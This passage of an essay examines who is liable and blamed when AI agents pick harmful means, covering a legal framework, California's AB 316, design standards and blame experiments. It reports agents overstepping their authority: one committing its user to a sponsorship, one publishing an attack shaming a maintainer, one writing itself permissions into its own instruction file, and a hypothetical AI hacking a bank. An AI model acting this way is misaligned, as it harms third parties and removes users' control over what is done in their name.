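If the agent itself added "Don't stand down" to the rewritable file, the line was not the operator's instruction, and a system can't widen its own scope by writing itself a permission. But the operator allowed it to edit the file and has to explain why, much as Heyneman has to explain leaving the sponsorship to a system.

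### Yao's framework

Yao uses both cases to propose a way for courts to sort harmful steps. A user's intentions are hard to prove, and nobody can yet interpret a neural network well enough for a trial. Yao therefore relies on the interaction log, a timestamped record of what the user wrote, what the agent sent, which tools it used and what anyone approved. The court would use this log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

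A person and an AI system can interact in three ways. In *pure tool use*, the person controls each step and decides what to do with the output, as with a calculator. In *collaborative planning*, the person and the system divide the planning, and either may lead, though "collaborative" here doesn't imply a shared intention. In *autonomous drift*, the system changes its own subgoals or starts doing things without checking with the user.

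To classify a step, the court puts four questions to the log:

1. Does it contain an overall objective that a human set?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step crosses one if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or takes place outside the user's ordinary environment.

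If the chain is intact but the means was unauthorised, the case is collaborative planning. If there is no chain, or the agent pursued a new final aim that it never presented to a human, the case is drift. An agent that crosses a high-risk boundary should have asked first, but the crossing alone doesn't determine which type of case it is.

Yao then matches each type with rules that courts already apply to people:

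| Type | Example | Existing legal model | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A search engine | Rules on defective products and missing warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Collaborative planning, user sets the goal | The Davos sponsorship | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
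| Collaborative planning, user follows the system's advice | Lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional who failed to check, or the developer if the interface hid the uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm | Frolic and detour, then product liability | The developer |

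The control test distinguishes employees from independent contractors. If a business decides how its drivers make their deliveries, they are probably employees, and the business is liable for accidents they cause at work. If a homeowner hires a roofer to stop a leak and leaves the method to the roofer, the homeowner is generally not liable for the roofer's negligence. Yao thinks a user who writes "arrange a speaking slot" is like the homeowner.

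The law on employers' liability has long distinguished a "detour" from a "frolic". A delivery driver who goes a few streets out of the way for a sandwich is on a detour, and the employer remains liable. If the driver takes the van to another city to see a friend, that is a frolic, and the employer is not liable for an accident there. In Yao's view, a drifting agent is on a "computational frolic", so the user's liability ends completely and the developer is strictly liable for a design that let the system depart from the user's goal without checking.

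Under the four questions, the Davos sponsorship counts as collaborative planning because the agent chose it as a means to a goal that Heyneman had set. The lack of authorisation didn't make it a new aim. In Yao's view, a general request to arrange meetings shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment. The developer or deployer may therefore be liable if nothing capped the agent's spending or required confirmation before it agreed to terms. A court might assign part of the fault to Heyneman if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments.

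This seems a sensible verdict on scope, but Yao's treatment of the attack on Shambaugh is less convincing. According to Yao, the operator's delegation was collaborative planning, writing the attack moved towards drift because nothing in the operator's instructions supported it, and publishing it without review raised the question of design again. But by the second question, a step counts as drift only if no chain of means and ends connects it to the goal, and shaming a maintainer is a recognisable way to get code accepted, even though it is nasty. The lack of an instruction makes the attack unauthorised, but to show that the agent had a new aim, we would need a record of the subgoal it was pursuing when it began to write.

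Even with such a record, the second question is too easy to answer, because it concerns the subgoals the agent *stated*, and a model can write "to get the change accepted" before almost any step. A court would do better to look also at what the agent did when its actions could no longer affect whether the goal was met.

### Does setting only the result release the user?

The framework's boldest claim is that a user who sets only the result is generally not liable for the means. The comparison with contractors supports that claim less well than Yao suggests.

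If a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, the passer-by may have no claim against the homeowner but can sue the roofer, who may well be insured. Nobody can sue an AI system, so Yao puts the developer or deployer in the contractor's place, because they decided what the agent was able to do. That works reasonably well for Tasklet, a commercial product whose maker could have added a spending cap, but badly for MJ Rathbun. Its operator ran free software on a virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator was both the user and the closest thing to a deployer, so the liability that the contractor rule takes from the user falls on the same person again.

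The control test may not favour the user anyway. Courts usually look at whether the hirer had the *right* to control how the work was done, even if the hirer never used it. A roofer can tell a customer to stop interfering, but an AI agent normally accepts instructions about every message it sends, and its user can stop it halfway through a task. By this measure, Heyneman looks more like an absent employer than like a homeowner who hired a roofer. Yao could reply that a right to control is of little use to someone who is asleep, but a factory owner who sleeps during the night shift is still the workers' employer.

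The rule would also give people a reason to supervise less. Suppose two people run the same coding agent. One gives it detailed rules about how to treat other developers and reads its posts, and the other writes "you respond, dont ask me". If controlling the means brings liability, the first person faces more of it than the second. Yao avoids this by making the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. That is fairer, but it greatly weakens the bold claim, which now says only that users aren't automatically liable for the means, though they may be liable for carelessly leaving that choice to the system.

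The law on contractors already has exceptions along these lines. Someone who hires a contractor without taking reasonable care to find a competent one can be liable for that carelessness. The same rule extends easily to a user who gives a payment card to an agent known for buying things without permission. People also generally can't avoid liability for especially dangerous work, such as demolition, by hiring someone else to do it. It is less clear how this second rule would apply to AI agents. Arranging a speaking slot isn't dangerous, but an agent with a card and an email account can do a lot of damage while arranging one. Courts would have to decide whether to judge the danger by the errand or by the access the user gave the agent. Access seems the better guide because it determines what harm the agent can do.

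The analogy also fits the Davos case poorly because the rule about roofers concerns injuries to outsiders, whereas the organisers wanted a fee. Whether a person owes money under a deal made for them depends on whether whoever made it had authority, or appeared to have it. An auctioneer, for example, can be an independent contractor and still bind the seller to a sale. If Heyneman's arrangements gave the businessman good reason to think the sender of the messages could make offers for Heyneman, a court might hold Heyneman to the deal, however little he controlled the agent's methods.

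The comparison with frolics has a similar weakness. The law releases the employer because the driver is pursuing a personal purpose instead of the employer's, and the victim can still sue the driver. A drifting agent has no personal purpose of this kind and no money to pay damages. Releasing the user completely also seems too generous if the user made the drift more likely, for example by letting the agent rewrite its own instructions.

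Agents can also hire other agents, which makes the contractor rule even more awkward. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), proposes that whoever accepts a task should answer for all of it and not be able to blame subcontractors. If A delegates to B, and B passes part of the work to C, then A holds B liable for C's failure, and B has to seek compensation from C. This concerns what B owes to A rather than to injured outsiders, so it doesn't contradict the contractor rule. But it would prevent a delegate from reducing its own liability by delegating further.

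### California's AB 316

California addressed a related question in AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which bars defendants from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025), the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

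The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. In response, the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify that defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

The same analysis found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with the forbidden argument. It cites an attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

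AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't create a new liability. A plaintiff still has to show, for instance, that the defendant lacked ordinary care and that this caused the harm. In a Californian lawsuit about the sponsorship, neither Heyneman nor Tasklet could argue as a defense that the agent did it. Heyneman could argue that Tasklet should have capped spending, and Tasklet could argue that he gave the agent too much freedom. A court might also find that both had been careful and neither was liable, which is the outcome people who believe in responsibility gaps predict.

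Yao's contractor argument is compatible with the statute if the user presents it as a claim about the developer's fault. The frolic argument is harder to reconcile with the statute. A user who says, "The agent abandoned my goal and went off on its own, so I'm not liable," is very close to saying that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The user would have to argue instead that nobody could have foreseen the step, or that the developer had built a system prone to drift. The statute allows these arguments, which rest on what people knew and did.

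### The Reasonable Agent standard

Better design could prevent many of these disputes. Yao proposes that the law judge developers by a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four requirements:

- *Verification gates.* The agent must describe any high-risk step and get the user's approval before taking it.
- *Epistemic transparency.* When the agent gives advice that someone may rely on, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
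- *Runtime grounding.* The agent must check from time to time that it is still pursuing what the user wanted. Permissions that expire and limits on the number of tool calls are two ways to force such a check.
- *Forensic logging.* The developer or deployer must keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If records are missing, the court may hold this against whoever controlled them.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before certain commands. Yao objects that technical risks, such as changing a file, trigger these approval requests, while the standard also requires them for promises, payments and factual claims about people.

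Users could relax the gates by choosing an autonomous mode. Doing so could increase their share of the fault if they understood the specific risk, but it would not excuse a design in which "send replies autonomously" counts as permission to publish false accusations.

A court could check whether a product has these features without judging whether a model's output was reasonable. That is an advantage, but the features might do little good even when present. A gate would probably have stopped the sponsorship if it had shown the price. It is less likely to have stopped the attack on Shambaugh, because the operator habitually told the agent not to ask. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard and that users may get used to clicking through.

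### Delegation envelopes

An agent that asks before every step is of little use, so it needs a rule for when to ask. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that someone has authorised in advance. An action belongs to the envelope only if it is what the person asked for, rests on admissible information, follows a permitted method, and falls within the agent's authority.

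In one example, an employee's agent is asked to "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The agent must identify the right traveller and arrival deadline, use current company policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old, and follow the approved booking procedure. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. If those conditions are met, it can put a hold on a fare. If the increase is close to the cap, it asks before acting. It may not change an international itinerary without approval.

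Often the agent can't be certain whether an action meets the conditions. Armesto and Kolb therefore let it act only if its confidence reaches a threshold that rises with the severity of the action. If *a* is an action and *R*(*a*) its severity, the rule is:

Pr(*a* meets all four conditions) ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

They require only that α never fall as severity rises. One way to choose α is to compare the expected loss from going ahead with the loss from stopping to ask. Let *p* be the probability that the step is authorised, *L* the loss from taking it if it isn't, and *c* the loss from stopping to ask. The expected loss from going ahead is (1 − *p*)*L*, so the agent should go ahead only if (1 − *p*)*L* ≤ *c*, which means that *p* must be at least 1 − *c*/*L*.

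Suppose that interrupting the user costs 10 francs. Apart from the price of the sponsorship, the numbers in this table are invented:

| Step | Loss if unauthorised | Threshold | Agent's confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a contact to suggest coffee | 40 francs | 0.75 | 0.90 | Sends it |
| Pay a deposit on a meeting room | 100 francs | 0.90 | 0.85 | Asks first |
| Accept a sponsorship | 24,000 francs | 0.9996 | 0.97 | Asks first |

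The agent is more confident about the sponsorship than about the coffee, but it has to ask about the sponsorship because a 3 per cent chance of losing 24,000 francs is an expected loss of 720 francs, while asking costs 10. Its confidence must also cover all four conditions together. If it is 99 per cent sure of three of them and certain of the fourth, and the conditions are independent, its overall confidence is 0.99³, or about 0.97.

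The rule can fail if the agent considers each step separately. In this example, it could make a hundred payments of 40 francs without asking if it was at least 75 per cent confident about each. Armesto and Kolb therefore add conditions on whole sequences, including their cumulative risk. For example, a company might let the same person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for one payment.

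A more basic problem is that the agent may have to estimate its own confidence. Tomašev and colleagues say current AI models tend to be overconfident, and an agent that reports 0.9999 when it should report 0.9 would accept the sponsorship. For serious steps, a fixed limit that the model can't override is safer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. For high-stakes tasks, the agent would get access only when needed and only for that task, with human approval where appropriate. They count deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible, but drafting an email as reversible. This fits the advice from Tasklet's Andrew Lee to let an agent draft emails but not send them unchecked.

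Armesto and Kolb propose the envelope but report no experiments with it. They also stress that "authorised" means only that an action complies with the policy in force, which may be a bad one. If MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to shame anyone who rejected its code, the attack would have been within its scope. The decision would then have been the operator's, but the attack would have been no better for Shambaugh.

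## Whom observers blame when the system chose the means

Most people who hear that an AI agent has done harm never see its log or permissions, and they decide whom to blame from a short account of what happened. Psychologists study such judgements with vignettes, invented stories in which they vary one or two details to see how people's ratings change. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five vignette experiments about a person who sets a goal and a system that picks the means.

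### The bank hacking experiments

In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without mentioning banks or crime. The AI considers various options, decides that hacking is the best one, and breaks into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

Fifty people rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the loss, how much blame each deserved, and how well each could have foreseen the loss. A participant could therefore give full blame to both, or to neither. Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without Brown and without the AI. The average blame rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for Brown, and the AI also had higher average ratings for causation and foresight.

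The other four experiments each had about 160 new participants from Britain and the United States. The second compared three versions of the story. In one, Brown is "a malicious user" who tells the AI to get the money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. Another repeats the basic story. In the third, Brown tells the AI that he has political ideas and wants funds for a campaign, but he doesn't ask for anything. The AI concludes that money would increase its influence and sets out to get some. The table gives the average blame in all five experiments.

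| Experiment | Who chose the hacking | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic story | AI | 45 | 78 | – |
| 2. Three versions | Human | 87 | 47 | – |
| | AI | 50 | 74 | – |
| | AI, which also chose the goal | 49 | 73 | – |
| 3. Roles swapped | AI, and the human carried it out | 87 | 57 | – |
| | Human, after the AI set the goal | 94 | 26 | – |
| 4. Developer added | Human | 88 | 49 | 78 |
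| | AI | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| 5. AI split in two | Human | 93 | 48 (model), 50 (tool) | – |
| | AI | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | – |

In the second experiment, which has the clearest result, Brown's blame fell by 37 points and the AI's rose by 26 when he left the means open. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference to any rating.

Brown's average blame rating was 49 even when he had asked for nothing, though, so his 50 shouldn't be treated as the amount of blame people assign for leaving the means open. Perhaps some participants blame anyone who sets off a disaster, or choose the middle of the scale when they are unsure. Participants also disagreed a lot. The standard deviation for Brown's 50 was 31, so many must have thought him nearly innocent and many others very much to blame.

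In the third experiment, the AI gives the orders and Brown does the hacking. When the AI tells him only to make money and he decides to hack the bank, he gets a score of 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it made the same decision. The AI gets 26 for setting the open-ended goal, compared with 50 for Brown when he set it. Participants therefore judged the human more harshly than the AI in both roles. The comparison is imperfect because it uses different groups of people and the swapped story is odd, with the AI wanting the money for its own political campaign.

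### A careless developer and a divided machine

The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown specifies the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the hacking, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the problem. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both versions, although they rated its foresight at 81 when it knew of the danger and 62 when it had skipped the tests. They seem to have thought that failing to check was about as bad as knowing, which fits the idea that people are to blame for what they should have known.

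When the story included the developer, people rated Brown's blame for an open-ended request at 36, compared with 50 in the second experiment. This drop is surprising because the new story gives people an extra reason to blame him. He went grocery shopping while the AI worked, though the developer expected users to supervise it. The AI's blame rating did not change significantly.

The fifth experiment divided the AI into a language model, which interprets the request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. When the AI chose the means, participants rated Brown's blame at only 28. His conduct hadn't changed, and participants didn't have to divide a fixed total, so they could have blamed both parts of the AI without blaming Brown less.

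Carro and Lagnado measure both drops from the second experiment, where Brown wanted the money for a political campaign. The later stories leave the campaign out, as does the first, in which he got 45. Measured from the first story, the drop to 36 could be chance in samples of this size, but the drop to 28 is too large for that. So there is only weak evidence that people excuse the user when they hear about a developer, and better evidence that they excuse him when they hear about the parts of the machine.

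Participants also blamed the tool more than the model that had directed it. In a typical agent, the model decides which tool to call and the program runs it. The participants' blame nearly reverses this division of labour, although the story does describe the tool as acting "autonomously".

### Cars, robots and loan officers

Other experiments have found different patterns. Awad and Levine (2020) asked people about cars with a main driver and a second driver who could step in. Either could be a human or a machine, and in every story the car killed a pedestrian. If the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved, participants blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. But if the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the machine less than the human. The gap was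 about 17 points out of 100 in the first two studies but under three points in the largest, which had 2,000 participants, so its size is uncertain.

Observers seem to blame a machine less when a human shares control with it. A fully automated car got a blame score of 76 for failing to avoid the pedestrian, while a machine that shared control with a human got 60 as the main driver and 49 as the second. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, ruled out a difference in perceived competence as the explanation, since participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent. That version also mentions the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, after which a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence for it.

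*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) varied who made a decision while keeping the decision itself the same. Its 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot that can take its own decisions. The versions also differ in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and in what happened next. In some, a dry season follows and many people fall ill, while in others heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody does.

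What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on blame, and it mattered for all three kinds of agent. The kind of agent had only a small effect, mainly when people fell ill. In those cases, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the firm. They even blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, though the difference was barely significant when the robot knew of the danger and not significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible.

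People also blame a machine more if it seems to have a mind. In one experiment in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo 2024), some participants read that an AI that had unfairly allocated vaccines was "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked hiking and had a dog. They rated its fault at 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.4 among people who read a plain description, but they didn't blame the humans any less. In another experiment, participants had to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility for showing violent videos to a small child. When the AI had a name and a personality, its share rose from about 6 to 10 per cent and the company's fell from 29 to 23, though the fixed total meant that any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's.

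These shares are much smaller than the AI's 74 in the bank story, and the scale explains only part of the difference. If we turn the average ratings from the experiment with the developer into rough shares, the AI still gets about 37 per cent. The stories also differ, since Joo's AIs did badly at the job their makers had given them, such as sorting videos, while the bank AI turned to crime on its own initiative.

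In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told participants that a two-member team at a bank had falsified clients' financial information, but not which member had done it. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two. The first employee got 51 out of 100 when the other member was human, and about 65 when it was an AI system. Across four studies with some 1,800 people, the difference ranged from 7 to 14 points, and it appeared even when participants imagined being the employee. All four studies used a bank's loan team, so it isn't clear how far the result extends.

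*In the loop, out of sync*, a conference abstract, describes a hospital system that wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. The 260 participants in the first experiment judged the system much the same whether a nurse had to approve each decision, could only step in, or had no role once it was running. Their judgments of the nurse, the hospital's IT staff and its board depended on whether a human was involved at all, but hardly on whether the nurse had to approve each decision or could only step in, a distinction that regulators care about a great deal. A second experiment with 520 people found that bad design increased the blame for the IT staff and the board but did not reduce the blame for the nurse, which is what we would expect from the idea of a moral crumple zone.

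### Why the answers differ

Asking who broke a rule resolves much of the disagreement. When the bank AI chose to hack, Brown had only asked for money. That is no more wrong than driving on a safe course until the other driver swerves. In both cases, people blame the one party that did something wrong. When Brown ordered the hacking, he and the AI both broke a rule, and people blamed the human more, as they did when both drivers were careless.

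Brown's shopping trip looks like an exception. The developer thought he should have been watching, yet participants gave him only 36, probably because few people think you have to watch an assistant work, whereas everyone knows a driver must watch the road. If it becomes well known that agents overspend or send foolish messages, people may come to think it careless to leave one unattended overnight, and they would then have less sympathy for someone like Heyneman.

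Closeness to the harm only partly explains whom people blamed. In an earlier experiment where one person told another to do something harmful, participants generally picked the person who did it as the main cause. The bank AI was also closest to the harm, but when it was following Brown's explicit order, people blamed Brown much more than the AI. Closeness may still explain why they blamed the tool more than the language model, since both were parts of the same machine and the tool acted last.

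Carro and Lagnado prefer an explanation based on autonomy. People may think that an AI can hardly refuse an explicit order, whereas a human can. This would explain why a human who carried out an AI's order to hack a bank got a blame rating of 87, while an AI that carried out a human's order got 47. It doesn't explain why the AI got no more blame when it chose the goal as well. Blame seems to depend on who chose the hacking rather than on how much freedom the system had overall.

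Autonomy also helps to reconcile the findings of the bank experiments with those of the loan-team study. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, which accounted for just under half of the extra responsibility they assigned to the employee. Seeing a mind in the AI did not account for it. But their participants didn't know who had made the mistake, while those in the bank experiments read that the AI had decided "autonomously" to hack. People apparently blame the system when they know it chose the step, and otherwise assume that the person was in charge. Real cases usually begin with this uncertainty. The Davos organisers pursued Heyneman when they could not yet know what he had told his agent.

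The bank experiments don't show whether people blamed Brown less because he left the means open or because he meant no harm, and a theory of delegation needs to distinguish the two. Except in the experiment with swapped roles, he intended a crime whenever he chose the means and had an innocent aim whenever the AI chose them. To test the two explanations separately, researchers could describe one user who says "make money, and don't tell me how" in the hope that the AI will break the law, and another who specifies a method without realising that it is illegal. If people blamed the first user heavily and the second lightly, leaving the means open would matter much less than the original results suggest. The crime is also extreme, so the experiments don't show how people would judge an agent that merely agreed to an expensive sponsorship.

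### What ordinary judgement is worth

None of this settles who is in fact responsible. Carro and Lagnado say they aim to explain people's judgements, not endorse them. But they also argue that their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still blamed humans when the AI had chosen the means. That conclusion is premature, because believers in a gap think that in some cases nobody deserves blame, and people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it. The developer in the stories had also been careless, and even Sparrow accepts that negligent programmers are responsible. A proper test would need a careful developer and a careful user.

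There are still reasons to take such judgements seriously. Stuart and Kneer point out that blame is a social practice, so if enough people blame machines, their blame will eventually matter morally and legally, even if it began as a mistake. *In the loop, out of sync* adds that people may not comply with rules about responsibility that they find arbitrary. Philosophers also constantly appeal to intuitions about cases such as the child in the bank robbery or the lorry driver, and surveying a few hundred strangers is a useful check on whether other people share those intuitions. Anyone who thinks it is common sense that whoever sets a goal is responsible for every step towards it has to explain why people blame Brown so much less when he leaves the means open.

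The ratings also respond to things that can't affect what anyone deserves. Describing the AI as two components doesn't make Brown a better person. A dry season doesn't make a robot less guilty of using a dangerous fertiliser, and owning a fictional dog doesn't make a program more guilty. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, mention an experiment in which people gave a robot more blame or credit if it behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour hadn't directly contributed to the result.

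It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a machine. People can blame the brakes for a crash without resenting them. In the basic bank story, participants rated the AI almost the same for cause and blame, 80 and 78, so some may have meant only that the AI was what went wrong. But they did distinguish the two words when the AI followed Brown's order, rating it 62 for cause and 47 for blame. Participants in the fertiliser experiment were just as willing to agree that the robot "knew" about the pollution as that it "had information" about it, which suggests that they weren't just speaking loosely. If Keshet is right that language models can't bear commitments, people who seriously blame one are making a mistake.

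A sensible approach is to give weight to a pattern of blame if it recurs across experiments and has a good justification. In every version of the bank story, people blamed the user heavily for ordering the crime, and in the fertiliser story, what the agent knew mattered most. Both patterns fit the ordinary view that responsibility depends on control and knowledge. The effect of dividing the machine in two has no such justification, so it should not influence our judgment of what Brown deserves, even if it appears in every experiment.

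American courts can't easily set ordinary judgement aside, because juries decide how much each party was at fault. Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient towards faulty automated cars when a human driver has also made a mistake, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed instead. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem with generative AI. They taught 199 mock jurors what legal fault means and asked them to divide it among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system, and the AI itself. About 36 per cent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI.

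The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Jurors often moved some of the AI's portion to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed it. This happened in between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how one calculates it.

A small shift of this kind can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000 and the jury finds the victim 1 per cent at fault. The victim loses $1,000 of the compensation under comparative negligence, and all of it under the older rule of contributory negligence. Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care should be jointly and severally liable, which means that the victim could collect the whole award from any one of them. That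 would help when jurors shift the AI's blame to a user who has no money, but not when they shift it to the victim, because the court subtracts the victim's share before anyone pays.
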